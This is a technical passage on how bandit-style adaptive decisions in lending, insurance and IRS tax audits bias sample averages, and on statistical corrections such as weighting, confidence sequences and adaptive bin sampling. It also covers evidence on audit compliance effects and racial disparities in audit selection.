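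| Kilbertus and colleagues | 44.9 | 12% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Yang and colleagues | −14.7 | 35% | −1.7 | 29% |
| Rateike and colleagues | −17.2 | 12% | 2.2 | 25% |

The ranking of the methods depends on the dataset. Kilbertus and colleagues' method matched the ideal benchmark on German Credit but fell far behind it on Adult. Yang and colleagues' method lost money on both, though they designed it to correct estimates, not to maximise revenue.

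Retraining without exploration did about as well as Keswani and colleagues' own method. The differences are well within the standard errors, which are about 12 for their method on Adult and 4 on German Credit. This may be partly because the researchers created the starting data by simulating past decisions that had approved mostly good cases from the whole population. No kind of applicant was systematically missing, unlike in the lender's records, where groups B and C are missing.

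## Why averages of bandit data mislead, and the corrections

A lender that follows a bandit rule lends more to a group whose borrowers repay and less to a group whose borrowers default. Repayments therefore affect both a group's average repayment rate and the number of loans in that average, so the average tends to be too low.

### Stopping after a default

Suppose 80% of the people in a group would repay a loan. A lender makes one loan and makes a second only if the first borrower repays. The first borrower defaults 20% of the time, which gives an average repayment rate of 0%. The first repays and the second defaults 16% of the time, for an average of 50%, and both repay 64% of the time, for an average of 100%. The expected average is 0.16 × 50% + 0.64 × 100% = 72%, 8 points below the true rate.

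Each loan still has an 80% chance of repayment. If 1,000 branches followed this rule, they would make about 1,800 loans and 1,440 borrowers would repay, or 80%. But a branch whose first borrower defaults stops lending with an average of 0%, while a branch whose first borrower repays keeps lending, and its average may fall. A lender with one record for the group is like a single branch.

Larger trials have the same problem. The greedy lender in the previous section makes 20 trial loans to a group with a true repayment rate of 90%, and stops lending to the group if 17 or fewer borrowers repay, which happens 32% of the time. When it stops, its records show a repayment rate of 82% on average, and it makes no later loans that could correct that figure.

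Weighting removes the bias if the lender always has some chance of making the second loan. Suppose the lender makes it with probability 1 after a repayment and 0.1 after a default. The weighted estimate is ½(Y₁ + D₂Y₂/π₂), where Y is 1 for a repayment and 0 for a default, D₂ is 1 if the lender makes the second loan and 0 otherwise, and π₂ is the probability of making it.

| First loan | Second loan | Probability | Plain average | Weighted estimate |
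|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | Repaid | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Repaid | Default | 16% | 50% | 50% |
| Default | Not made | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Default | Repaid | 1.6% | 50% | 500% |
| Default | Default | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected value | | | 72.8% | 80% |

The proof for a fixed lottery still applies to each loan in turn. Whatever has happened so far, D₂ equals 1 with probability π₂, so D₂Y₂/π₂ averages 80%.

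But the correction depends on a rare record, a repayment after a default, which counts ten times. This occurs in about one trial in 62 and produces an impossible estimate of 500%. In the other trials, the weighted estimate averages 73%. Its mean squared error across all trials is 2.8 times that of the plain average.

### When the bias is always downward

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a general result for an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among several options and observes a result from the one it chose. The proof needs two conditions:

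- **Exploit.** If the algorithm would choose an option when its average so far is low, it would also choose it when that average is higher and everything else is the same.
- **Independence of irrelevant options.** When the algorithm passes over an option, that option's past results do not affect which of the others it picks.

Under these conditions, each option's expected sample average is at or below its true mean. The two are equal only if the number of times the algorithm chooses the option does not depend on that option's results. A lottery whose odds decrease on dates fixed in advance therefore avoids the bias. With only two options, such as lending to a group or refusing it, the first condition is enough. The greedy rule, ε-greedy, Thompson sampling and an upper confidence bound algorithm all satisfy both conditions.

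Nie and colleagues give exact formulas for a short example. In lending terms, the lender makes one loan to each of two groups, then a third loan to the group with the better result, or to group 1 if they tie. If the true repayment rates are μ₁ and μ₂, the biases are

bias₁ = −½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂  and  bias₂ = −½ μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁)

When the two groups' rates are 80% and 70%, the first group's average is 5.6 points too low and the second's is 2.1 points too low, so the better group has the larger bias.

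This downward bias is compatible with the winner's curse, the tendency to overrate whichever option looks best. The group that looks best at a given moment has probably been lucky, but which group that is varies from one history to another. Averaged over all histories, each group's sample mean is too low.

In simulations with two or five options, 8 to 40 rounds and outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, Nie and colleagues found biases between −0.25 and −0.37. The bias of ε-greedy nearly disappeared in long runs, but the greedy rule's bias was still about −0.2 after 1,000 rounds.

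They compared three corrections on ε-greedy data. Data splitting takes two observations each time, using one to make decisions and the other only for estimation. It is unbiased, but discarding half the data raised the squared error to between 123% and 135% of the plain average's. Inverse probability weighting raised it to between 244% and 399%. Their own method, a conditional maximum likelihood estimator, finds the true means that make the observed results most likely, given the sequence of choices the algorithm made. It removed over 90% of the bias and lowered the squared error to between 52% and 94% of the plain average's. However, the analyst must know the algorithm and add random noise to its choices while it runs, so the method can't correct old records.

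### Why an unbiased estimate can have a bad margin of error

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. The usual formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes that the estimate is normally distributed. Weighted bandit data can violate this assumption in two ways.

The first problem is that tiny probabilities produce very large weights. Suppose a bandit rule has cut a group's chance of a loan to 0.1%, and 10,000 members apply, 80% of whom would repay. On average, the lender makes 10 loans and 8 are repaid, and each repayment gets a weight of 1,000. If only 3 are repaid, the estimated repayment rate is 30% with a standard error of 17 points, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 64%, below the true rate. Across repeated samples, the interval misses the true rate about 11% of the time instead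 of 5%, and over nine in ten of those misses are too low.

The second problem can persist in large samples. If lending to a group is close to break-even, the rule may never settle on a decision. In one history it keeps lending to half the applicants, and in another it cuts back to 1%. With 10,000 applicants and plain weights, the standard error is 1 point in the first history and 9 points in the second. Across histories, the estimate's distribution is a mixture of a narrow one and a wide one, which isn't normal. The repayments used in the estimate also affect which history occurs, so the estimate's error is linked to its apparent precision.

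### Floors and steadier weights

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum selection probability, or floor, π_min. The variance of the weighted repayment rate over T applicants is then at most p/(Tπ_min), where p is the true rate. For 10,000 applicants and a rate of 80%, a 1% floor keeps the standard error below 9 points and a 10% floor keeps it below 3. Regret grows linearly with T, as it does with a fixed lottery.

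Another approach is to give less weight to periods when the lender made few loans. A review of the field by Freidling, Zhao and Gao (2024), in *Selective Randomization Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, credits Hadad and colleagues (2021), among others, with adaptive weights that make the estimate approximately normal again. The method starts with a doubly robust score for each applicant t,

Γₜ = mₜ + (Dₜ/πₜ)(Yₜ − mₜ)

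where mₜ is a prediction based only on earlier outcomes. If the predictions are good, the variance of the score is about p(1 − p)/πₜ. Multiplying each score by √πₜ makes the variance the same for every applicant, which suggests the estimate

μ̂ = Σ √πₜ Γₜ / Σ √πₜ

with a standard error of √(Σ πₜ(Γₜ − μ̂)²) / Σ √πₜ. Suppose the lender approves half of the first 5,000 applicants and 1% of the next 5,000. With equal weights, the standard error is 2.9 points. With the √πₜ weights, it is 1.0.

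Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020) correct for adaptivity in batches. The lender fixes the odds at the start of each batch, so earlier outcomes can't influence who gets a loan during the batch. For one group's repayment rate, batch b has n_b loans and an observed rate ȳ_b, and

Z_b = √n_b (ȳ_b − p) / √(p(1 − p))

is approximately standard normal whatever happened in earlier batches. The sum of the B values divided by √B is then also standard normal, and the confidence interval consists of every p for which it lies between −1.96 and 1.96. Suppose 76 of 100 borrowers repay in the first batch, so the lender cuts back, and 22 of 25 repay in the second. The plain average is 78.4%. The batch method weights the two rates by √n_b, or 10 and 5, and gives 80%, plus or minus about 7 points.

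Both methods give more weight to some periods than others, so they assume that the repayment rate stays the same over time. If the economy worsens in the second period, the combined estimate doesn't describe either period. Freidling and colleagues add that these methods are technically complex and cover only simple adaptive designs.

Better estimates can also improve the bandit's decisions. *Online Multiarmed Bandits with Adaptive Inference* modifies Thompson sampling to use such estimators, which were designed for analysis after an experiment.

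### Intervals that hold at any time

An ordinary interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. A lender that recalculates it after every loan, and stops when it dislikes the answer, gives chance many opportunities to mislead it. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at once with 95% probability. Howard and colleagues (2021) developed versions that make few assumptions about the data. For yes-or-no outcomes, a standard formula is

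|ȳₙ − p| < (1/n) √[ (n/4 + ρ) · ln( (n/4 + ρ)/(ρα²) ) ]  for every n

where ȳₙ is the plain average after n loans, α is the permitted error rate, here 5%, and ρ is a positive number that the lender chooses beforehand to make the interval tightest around a given sample size. With ρ = 12.5, the margin after 400 loans is 7.6 points. A fixed-size interval with the same cautious assumption about variance has a margin of 4.9. The plain average is still biased, but the wider margin allows for that. The formula requires only that each new borrower from the group repays with probability p, whatever happened before.

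This gives the lender a safe stopping rule, which is to keep lending to a group until the whole interval is below the break-even repayment rate of 87%. The chance of ever dropping a group that repays at 87% or more is at most 5%. The greedy lender has a 32% chance of dropping a group that repays at 90%. But if a group's true rate is 80%, the safe rule takes about 470 loans to drop it, at a cost of about 3,800.

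### Tests that allow for a change of plan

Randomisation tests rely only on the lottery. They calculate how often a different draw would have produced a result at least as strong if the decision had no effect on anyone. The outcome must be observed for everyone, so they can't test repayment, but they could test whether getting a loan raises a person's income.

Suppose a lender gives loans to two of four applicants by lottery and ranks all four by income growth a year later, from 1 (lowest) to 4. It repeats the trial with four new applicants only if the borrowers' ranks add up to more than the others'. In both rounds, the borrowers hold the top two ranks. Each round has six possible draws, so there are 36 combinations. Only the actual one gives a result this strong, so the naive p-value, the probability of such a result by chance, is 1/36, or 2.8%.

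But the second round took place only because the first looked promising. Only two of the six possible first-round draws would have led to it, those giving loans to ranks 3 and 4 or to ranks 2 and 4. That leaves 2 × 6 = 12 combinations and a p-value of 8.3%, which no longer meets the conventional 5% threshold. Ignoring the first round would also be valid, but it discards data and raises the p-value to 1/6, or 16.7%.

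Freidling, Zhao and Gao, whose method appeared in its published form in 2026, generalise this calculation. If Z is the actual draw, Z* a redraw, T a measure of the effect and S₁ the decision made after the first stage, the p-value is

P( T(Z*) ≥ T(Z) | S₁(Z₁*) = S₁(Z₁) )

They prove that the false-positive rate stays at or below its nominal level whichever decision the first stage leads to. The test doesn't require a model of the outcomes, and people's outcomes don't have to be independent or follow the same distribution. It does assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome and that each person takes part only once. In large trials, the analyst estimates the probability from computer-generated redraws. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (Yanagi, 2026) extends the approach to experiments in which researchers first test whether people affect each other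 and then choose their main analysis based on the result.

### What precision costs

No correction can recover information that the lender never collected. A bandit keeps its regret low by making few loans to groups that look bad, so it learns little about them.

If the lender makes m loans to group B, it loses 8m, and the standard error of the group's default rate is 0.4/√m. The standard error times the square root of the loss is 0.4√8, or about 1.13, for any m, so the lender has to lose four times as much to halve the error.

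Simchi-Levi and Wang (2025), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, prove that something like this holds for any policy and any estimator. Their basic theorem concerns two actions with bounded outcomes and an average difference Δ between them that does not shrink as the number of cases n grows. Let R_ν(n, π) be the expected regret of policy π in situation ν, and let e_ν(n, Δ̂ₙ) = E|Δ̂ₙ − Δ_ν| be the expected error of the estimated difference. Then for every π and Δ̂ₙ,

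max_ν [ e_ν(n, Δ̂ₙ) · √R_ν(n, π) ] = Ω(1)

The right-hand side means that the product stays above some positive constant however large n is. The maximum is over all situations, so a method may do better in some but not in all. A design is Pareto optimal if no other design lowers its regret or its error without raising the other. Simchi-Levi and Wang prove that a design is Pareto optimal exactly when the product grows no faster than a power of log n.

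| Growth of regret | Regret when applicants rise from 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Largest guaranteed fall in error |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to n | × 100 | ÷ 10 |
| Proportional to √n | × 10 | ÷ 3.2 |
| Proportional to log n | × 1.5 | ÷ 1.2 |

An algorithm with logarithmic regret, which bandit theorists usually admire, therefore learns almost nothing more about the worse action from the extra 990,000 applicants.

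Simchi-Levi and Wang's design lets the experimenter choose a point on this frontier. Once the evidence shows which action is worse, the algorithm keeps taking it with a probability proportional to t^−α, where t counts the cases so far and α lies between 0 and 1. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret grows as n^(1−α) and the error shrinks as n^(−(1−α)/2). The next table applies a simplified version to group B over ten batches of 10,000 applicants, with a 10%/k^α chance of a loan in batch k. This schedule is fixed in advance, so the plain average is unbiased.

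| α | Loans to group B | Cost | Standard error (points) | Error × √cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 24,000 | 0.73 | 113 |
| 0.5 | 1,506 | 12,050 | 1.03 | 113 |
| 1 | 879 | 7,030 | 1.35 | 113 |

In their simulations of 1,000 cases, each repeated 1,000 times, an upper confidence bound algorithm had the lowest regret and a fair-coin trial gave the most reliable estimates. With higher values of α, the estimates were still close to the truth on average, but individual runs produced more outliers, and more extreme ones. The researchers suggest that inverse probability weights may be partly responsible.

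### Recent designs

*Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) shows that a much simpler design can also reach the frontier. It chooses every action equally often at first, then switches to upper confidence bounds, and uses only the first phase for estimation. With K actions and T cases, a first phase of about √(KT) cases is enough, up to constants and logarithmic factors. For a lender with two actions and a million applicants, that is about 1,400 people. The estimate needs no correction, because no outcome influenced who got a loan in the first phase, but it goes out of date if the applicants change. Zhang and Wang also drop the assumption that the difference between actions has a constant size, and their theorem covers cases where one person's treatment affects others.

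Zhang and Wang cite work by Duan and colleagues (2024) suggesting that regret and estimation error can reach their best levels at once if applicants vary enough. This condition, covariate diversity, also makes greedy rules work, but our lender doesn't meet it.

The worst-case theorem may also be too pessimistic for a particular lender. In *Beyond ATE*, Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi (2025) work out the best achievable trade-off for each individual situation when the effect of a decision varies with people's features. They assume only that average outcomes change gradually with those features. Their algorithm divides people into segments, stops experimenting in a segment once one action is clearly better, and divides the remaining segments more finely. They prove that a fixed randomised trial and a pure regret-minimising bandit are both strictly worse than the best designs. They also prove that the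 final policy performs equally well in the long run whichever point on the frontier the experimenter chooses, so a cautious experiment need not produce a worse policy.

Other recent papers study the trade-off in more complicated settings. Hongrui, Cao and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design*, analyse algorithms that choose a set of actions at once, as a tax authority does when it picks returns to audit. They find that seeing the result of each action, rather than only the total, allows a much better trade-off, mainly because the estimates improve. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) adds a third objective, confidence intervals that stay valid throughout the experiment.

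### Choosing the odds with entropy

Most of these methods assume that the same few options keep recurring. But an insurer or tax authority faces thousands of new cases each period, has a budget to check K of them, and wants both to catch fraud and to estimate the total. *Entropy Regularization for Population Estimation* (Chugg, Henderson and colleagues) addresses this problem by setting the selection probabilities before each draw.

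Ideally, the agency would maximise its expected findings minus a penalty for the variance of the estimate. But in a fixed-size sample the variance depends on the probability that each pair of cases is selected together, which makes the calculation intractable. Chugg and colleagues replace the variance with entropy, H = −Σ π(x) log π(x), which is highest when the probabilities are equal. If φ̂(x) is the predicted reward from case x and the agency picks one case, it maximises

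Σ π(x)φ̂(x) + βH

and the solution is π(x) = exp(φ̂(x)/β) / Σ exp(φ̂(z)/β). For a budget of K cases, the agency multiplies these probabilities by K, sets any above 1 to 1, and recalculates the rest. A high β spreads the selections out, and a low β concentrates them on the cases with the highest predictions.

The next table applies the formula to the insurer from the section on randomising, assuming that the predictions are right and the draws are independent. The insurer has 10,000 low-risk claims with a 1% fraud rate, 1,000 high-risk claims with a 25% fraud rate, and a budget of 1,000 investigations.

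| β | Chance for a low-risk claim | Chance for a high-risk claim | Frauds found | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9% | 11.3% | 37 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 7.5% | 24.9% | 70 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 4.8% | 52.4% | 136 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 0.8% | 92.4% | 232 | 114 |

Uniform selection found 32 frauds, and its estimate of the total had a standard error of 59. A β of 0.1 found four times as many frauds and estimated the total more precisely. Lowering β to 0.05 found another 96 frauds but more than doubled the standard error.

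A second version replaces entropy with a penalty for moving away from probabilities proportional to predicted reward, which makes π(x) proportional to φ̂(x)exp(φ̂(x)/β). Both versions use Pareto sampling to draw exactly K cases. The agency draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each case, calculates V = U(1 − π)/((1 − U)π), and selects the K cases with the smallest V. This is fast, but the true selection probabilities differ slightly from the intended ones. The difference shrinks as K grows.

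Chugg and colleagues tested both versions on two US census surveys (the Current Population Survey and the American Community Survey), a voter turnout data set and insurance claims from Allstate. They selected cases at random in the first period, then used random forest models to predict the rewards. The budget covered about 1% to 10% of the cases in each period. They mainly compared their results with those of adaptive bin sampling, an earlier method that draws cases from groups with similar predictions.

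Both entropy methods had lower variance than adaptive bin sampling at the same reward on all four data sets, except occasionally when rewards were low. This was true for both inverse probability weighting and doubly robust estimates. Weighted estimates had the least bias and purely model-based estimates the most. Doubly robust estimates fell in between because slightly inexact probabilities leave some of the model's error uncorrected. At high rewards, weighted estimates from the entropy methods stayed nearly unbiased, while those from adaptive bin sampling became more biased.

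The model-based estimates were hard to rely on because their quality depended on how well the model fitted the data. On the Current Population Survey, the model explained between 58% and 64% of the variance in rewards at every value of β tested. On the American Community Survey, it explained between 13% and 70%, and the fit was much better with more exploration.

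## Tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, usually finds out what people failed to report only by auditing them. It runs operational audits of returns that look wrong, to bring in money, and research audits of a random sample of returns, to measure how much tax people fail to report. Academic and IRS researchers have tested whether a single bandit method could do both jobs.

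### Two kinds of audit

The IRS runs its research audits through the National Research Program. It sorts tax returns into classes by income and claimed tax credits, divides each class into strata and draws returns at random from each stratum. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) puts the sample at about 15,000 returns a year. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) counts about 148 million returns for 2014, so the average chance of a research audit was about 1 in 10,000. The IRS carried out 780,627 operational audits of that year's returns, or about 1 for every 190 returns.

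Operational audits usually cover a few issues, and most take place by mail. In a research audit, the examiner checks almost every line of the return. The IRS knows each sampled return's selection probability, so it can weight the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. It also uses the research audits to train a risk score, the Discriminant Function, to predict which returns need a significant correction. A high score raises a return's chance of an operational audit.

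The IRS uses research audits, not operational audits, to train this score and to estimate the individual underreporting part of the tax gap. This protects both from the self-confirming loop, because research audits include people the score would never have picked. But research audits made up only about 2% of all audits of 2014 returns, so the IRS doesn't use most of its audit results for either purpose.

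Random selection can't reveal income that examiners fail to find. The Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024) puts the tax gap for tax years 2014 to 2016 at $496 billion a year, about 15% of the tax owed. The research audits found $145 billion a year in tax that individuals had underreported. The IRS raised this to $278 billion by comparing how much different examiners find on similar lines of a return, so almost half of the final figure comes from a statistical adjustment. In a pilot, two teams of examiners reviewed the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million and generally identified different problems.

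### The sample since 2015

GAO lists the approximate size of the research sample for each tax year.

| Tax year | Returns sampled | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | Stratified random sample |
| 2006–2015 | 12,500–14,200 a year | Stratified random sample, with three years combined for each estimate |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Only the cases needed to estimate improper payments |
| 2017–2018 | 4,000 a year | Updated version of the old design |
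| 2019 | 8,000 | Half by the old method, half by a new one |
| 2020 | 1,500 | New method, random part only |
| 2021 | 4,000 | New method: 1,500 random and 2,500 high-risk |

The IRS attributes the cuts to declining resources, and its officials told GAO they expected the sample to stay at 4,000. The new method uses machine-learning models to predict how likely each return is to be wrong and by how much. For the random part, the IRS groups returns by how much they could teach it about types of misreporting that are new or that recent research audits have missed, then draws 1,500 at random from the groups. Every return has some chance of selection, so overlap holds. For the high-risk part, it picks 2,500 of the remaining returns with a high predicted chance of a large correction.

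With the same design, an estimate from 1,500 random returns would have a standard error about three times as large as one from 14,200. Estimates for smaller groups are also less precise. The old sample included more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes, and the new one includes fewer than 500. IRS officials acknowledge the loss of precision and are looking for ways to add operational audits to the estimates. Adding those audits would bring back the selective labels problem unless officials can correct for how the IRS chose the cases.

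The IRS dropped the old method after tax year 2019, before it had evaluated the new one. GAO recommended better documentation and an evaluation plan. By August 2025, according to GAO's follow-up, the IRS had documented how the models work and had written part of the plan. Officials said in May 2025 that work on a procedure for validating the models was on hold because of competing priorities.

The IRS's projected tax gap of $696 billion for 2022 still draws on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, according to Barry Johnson, a former head of IRS research, in his commentary *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. The next update was due in autumn 2025, and the IRS still listed it as delayed when he wrote in 2026. He adds that the agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned how useful the estimates are.

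Staff losses have affected both kinds of audit. Holtzblatt (2026) told Congress in *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026* that the share of individual returns audited fell from 1% for 2010 to 0.3% for 2020, and that one in four revenue agents left between January and May 2025. Holtzblatt also warned that Congress would have no reliable data on compliance with the new deductions for tips and overtime before they expire at the end of 2028. Audit revenue fell from $10.0 billion in fiscal 2024 to $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Treasury inspector general figures reported by CFO Brew.

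### How adaptive bin sampling works

Henderson and colleagues wanted each audit to serve both purposes. They designed adaptive bin sampling, the method that Chugg and colleagues compared with their entropy rules. Each year, a tax office with a budget of K audits takes these steps:

1. It uses a model trained on past audits to predict r̂, the correction that an audit of each return would produce. It can choose to audit the few returns with the highest predictions outright.
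2. It turns each prediction into a score between 0 and 1, ρ̂ = 1/(1 + exp(−α(r̂ − κ))), where κ is the K-th highest prediction. A return exactly at this cut-off scores ½. With a large α, nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1. With a small α, they are all close to ½.
3. It groups returns with similar scores into strata, each containing at least as many returns as there are audits left to assign.
4. It gives each stratum h a probability proportional to its average score λ_h, so π_h = λ_h / Σλ.
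5. It draws a stratum with these probabilities, then draws a return from that stratum with equal chances. It repeats this until it has used up its budget.
6. After the audits, it weights each correction by one over that return's selection probability.

Suppose a tax office has 1,000 returns and can audit 20, and it doesn't select any outright.

| Stratum | Returns | Average score | Probability per draw | Expected audits | Chance per return | Weight | Average correction |
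|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 0.04 | 5% | 1 | 0.14% | 700 | $100 |
| Middle | 250 | 0.20 | 25% | 5 | 2% | 50 | $1,000 |
| High | 50 | 0.56 | 70% | 14 | 28% | 3.6 | $6,000 |

The office finds $89,100 on average, compared with $12,400 if it chose 20 returns to audit uniformly at random. The weighted results average $620,000, the true total for all 1,000 returns.

An individual estimate can be far off when a selection probability is tiny. If the office audits one person in the low stratum and finds a $5,000 mistake, that result adds $3.5 million to the estimate, more than five times the true total. The researchers therefore let the office set a minimum probability for each stratum. Raising the low stratum's probability to 20% would reduce its weight to 175, but it would move three audits away from strata where they would find more.

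### The experiment on past audits

Henderson and colleagues tested the method on the research audits from 2006 to 2014. They treated these audits as the whole population because the IRS knew the result for any return a method picked. The models used 500 features, including every value on the tax return. The outcome was the correction the IRS made.

The researchers ran each method 20 times with different random seeds. In each run, the method received a random 80% of each year's returns, a little over 10,000, and could audit 600 of them. The results arrived a year late, so choices for 2008 could use only the audits from 2006. All methods chose at random in the first two years. They then used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

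In the next table, bias is the average percentage error of the estimated mean correction, and spread is the standard deviation of that error across runs. The combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. The last column shows the share of audits that led to a correction under $200, which the researchers counted as finding nothing.

| Method | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Combined error | Found nothing |
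|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive bin sampling, highest revenue | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 31% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, steadier setting | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% | 25% | 38.3% |
| ε-greedy, estimate from its random audits only | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38% | 38.3% |
| ε-greedy, estimate from the model | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 10% | 38.3% |
| Greedy | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 19% | 36.5% |
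| Upper confidence bound | $42.4M | 15.3% | 9.4% | 18% | 38.6% |
| All audits random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 15% | 53.1% |

Adaptive bin sampling found 95% as much tax as the greedy rule, with overlapping confidence intervals. It found more than three times as much as random audits and examined far fewer people who had reported correctly. The method's steadier setting found $1 million less tax over nine years but reduced the spread from 31.0% to 24.5%.

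The 0.4% bias is an imprecise estimate, because with a spread of 31%, the average of 20 runs could easily be off by 7% through chance alone. The proof that the weighted estimate is unbiased is stronger evidence than the simulation. The ε-greedy estimate from random audits is also unbiased in theory, although its average error in these runs was 4.3%.

The unbiased estimates were not more accurate in this experiment. The greedy rule had a smaller combined error than adaptive bin sampling, and ε-greedy with a model-based estimate had the smallest. The model-based estimate reuses information from earlier years, but the weighted estimate does not. Henderson and colleagues still consider model-based estimates unacceptable for many public uses because nothing guarantees that their bias will be small. Federal guidelines in 2018 required agencies to produce statistically valid estimates of improper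 payments, though later guidelines allowed more discretion. The case for unbiased estimates is stronger at the real IRS's scale, because with many more than 600 audits, random error would shrink but a persistent bias would not.

The greedy rule collected the most money, as the theory of covariate diversity suggests it might. Tax returns vary widely, the mix changes each year and the model makes mistakes, so even a greedy rule leads to audits of many kinds of people. The researchers warn that this variety may not be enough in a larger population.

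The upper confidence bound rule chose more people with high incomes than the greedy rule without finding more tax. Corrections are harder to predict at high incomes, and the rule gives a bonus for uncertainty whether the IRS knows little about a group or the group's results are naturally erratic. In general, the methods that found more tax also chose people with higher incomes.

No taxpayer faced an audit because of these simulations. The simulated office audited about 1 in 18 returns, a much larger share than the IRS does. The experiment also left out differences in audit costs, the effect of audits on other taxpayers, and income that examiners had missed. The researchers wrote that the IRS was using this and related research to improve audit selection, but that it would not use any model from the paper directly.

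### Objections from the IRS

Henderson presented the work at a webinar that the IRS hosted with the Tax Policy Center, a research group. According to Tim Shaw's *Machine Learning May Improve Audit Efficiency, Study Finds*, Nina Olson, a former National Taxpayer Advocate, asked why the IRS needs random audits if machine learning can select better ones. Henderson replied that a model without random data can get stuck in a feedback loop and keep sampling the same area.

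Alan Plumley of the IRS's research division raised three objections:

- Audits vary widely in cost, so the IRS should choose them by revenue per dollar spent. The paper also ignores the cost of introducing the new system.
- Unbiased estimates for individual lines of the tax return matter more than an unbiased estimate of the total gap.
- Adding more random audits may be cheaper than reworking the operational ones.

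Henderson agreed that cost matters but warned that the IRS might stop auditing parts of the income range because audits there were expensive, even if people there were misreporting.

The objection about cost is correct for the experiment, which assumed that every audit cost the same. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2025) estimate that $1 spent on audits of returns from 2010 to 2014 initially raised $2.17 on average. Audits of high-income taxpayers cost more, but the extra revenue more than covered the difference. Adaptive bin sampling could account for this by scoring returns on predicted revenue per dollar of audit cost, because the weights work for any known probabilities above zero. A minimum probability for each stratum would also answer Henderson's worry, since no group would drop out entirely.

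The line-item objection is harder to answer. A sample designed to find large corrections may include few returns with a particular credit or type of income, and those few may carry large weights. IRS officials raised a similar concern with GAO, saying that the smaller research sample may provide less information about some lines.

The experiment's figures make the third objection plausible. Random audits found an average of about $2,350 each, and audits chosen by adaptive bin sampling about $7,700. At that difference, 14,000 random audits a year would forgo about $75 million, less than 1% of the audit revenue for fiscal 2024. This estimate leaves out the staff time that line-by-line audits take. Plumley himself pointed out that random audits already made up a growing share of a shrinking total, which is an argument for doing fewer of them.

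### Effects of audits on compliance

An audit can raise revenue in three ways. The IRS collects the missing tax, the audited person may report more in later years, and other people may report more because they think an audit is more likely. Random audits help measure this last effect because they show how much a representative sample of people misreports each year, including people whose returns look normal.

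Plumley later worked on this question with colleagues at the IRS and MITRE, a research organisation. Their paper, *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns* (Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), used research audits from 2006 to 2015. The audit rate roughly halved between 2008 and 2014, but it fell by almost 80% for people with incomes between $200,000 and $1 million and no self-employment, and rose by 12% for one group with small self-employed businesses.

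The researchers compared the misreporting on each return with the audit rate for the same kind of taxpayer three years earlier, since audits take time to finish and news of them spreads slowly. They adjusted for the correct amount on the return and for characteristics such as age and use of a paid tax preparer. The table shows the estimated effect of raising the audit rate by one percentage point.

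| Item on the return | Change in misreporting per return |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | −$36 |
| Pensions, interest, dividends and benefits | No clear change |
| Partnership income and capital gains | −$447 |
| Self-employment, rent and farm income | −$392 |
| Deductions and other reductions of income | +$95 |
| Tax credits | +$95 |

Wages barely change because employers report them directly to the IRS. The researchers suspect that some people respond to higher audit rates by reporting more income and then overstating their deductions or credits. They estimate that $1 spent on audits raises about $3 directly and another $5 to $20 from other taxpayers. The estimated return is higher for the later years, when audit rates had fallen most. This version revises Plumley, Rodriguez and Grana (2024), in *More Than Meets the Eye*.

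The random sample makes the measurements of misreporting representative, but nobody randomised the audit rate. The analysis doesn't adjust for each year, so other national changes between 2006 and 2015, such as the recession, may account for part of the result. The researchers answer that present misreporting can't affect past audit rates, and that budget cuts caused most of the fall in those rates. Earlier studies estimated the effect on other taxpayers at 2 to 11 times the direct revenue, though a few found mixed evidence of any effect.

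Audits also change the behaviour of the people audited. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser estimate that, including later payments, $1 spent on auditing people in the top tenth of incomes yields more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median. Axios' *IRS deterrence effect is under fire* (2025) attributes much of this return to people underreporting less in the years after an audit. But Henderson and colleagues cite research suggesting that audits that find nothing can reduce later compliance, and more than half of the random audits in their experiment found nothing.

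### Racial disparities in audit selection

Elzayn and colleagues used random audits to investigate whom the IRS selects for operational audits. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They calculated the racial disparity in audit rates in two ways, one likely to understate it and one likely to overstate it. They checked this reasoning against North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race.

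The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers in 2014. Black taxpayers claim the earned income tax credit (EITC) more often, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more often than most other taxpayers, but this explains only part of the difference. Among EITC claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Race was not an input to the selection process, which is largely automated for these audits.

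The difference could have been due to Black claimants underreporting more, but operational audits can't show this because the IRS chose whom to examine. Random audits provide the missing figure. For a racial group j, the audit rate among members who underreported by an amount k is

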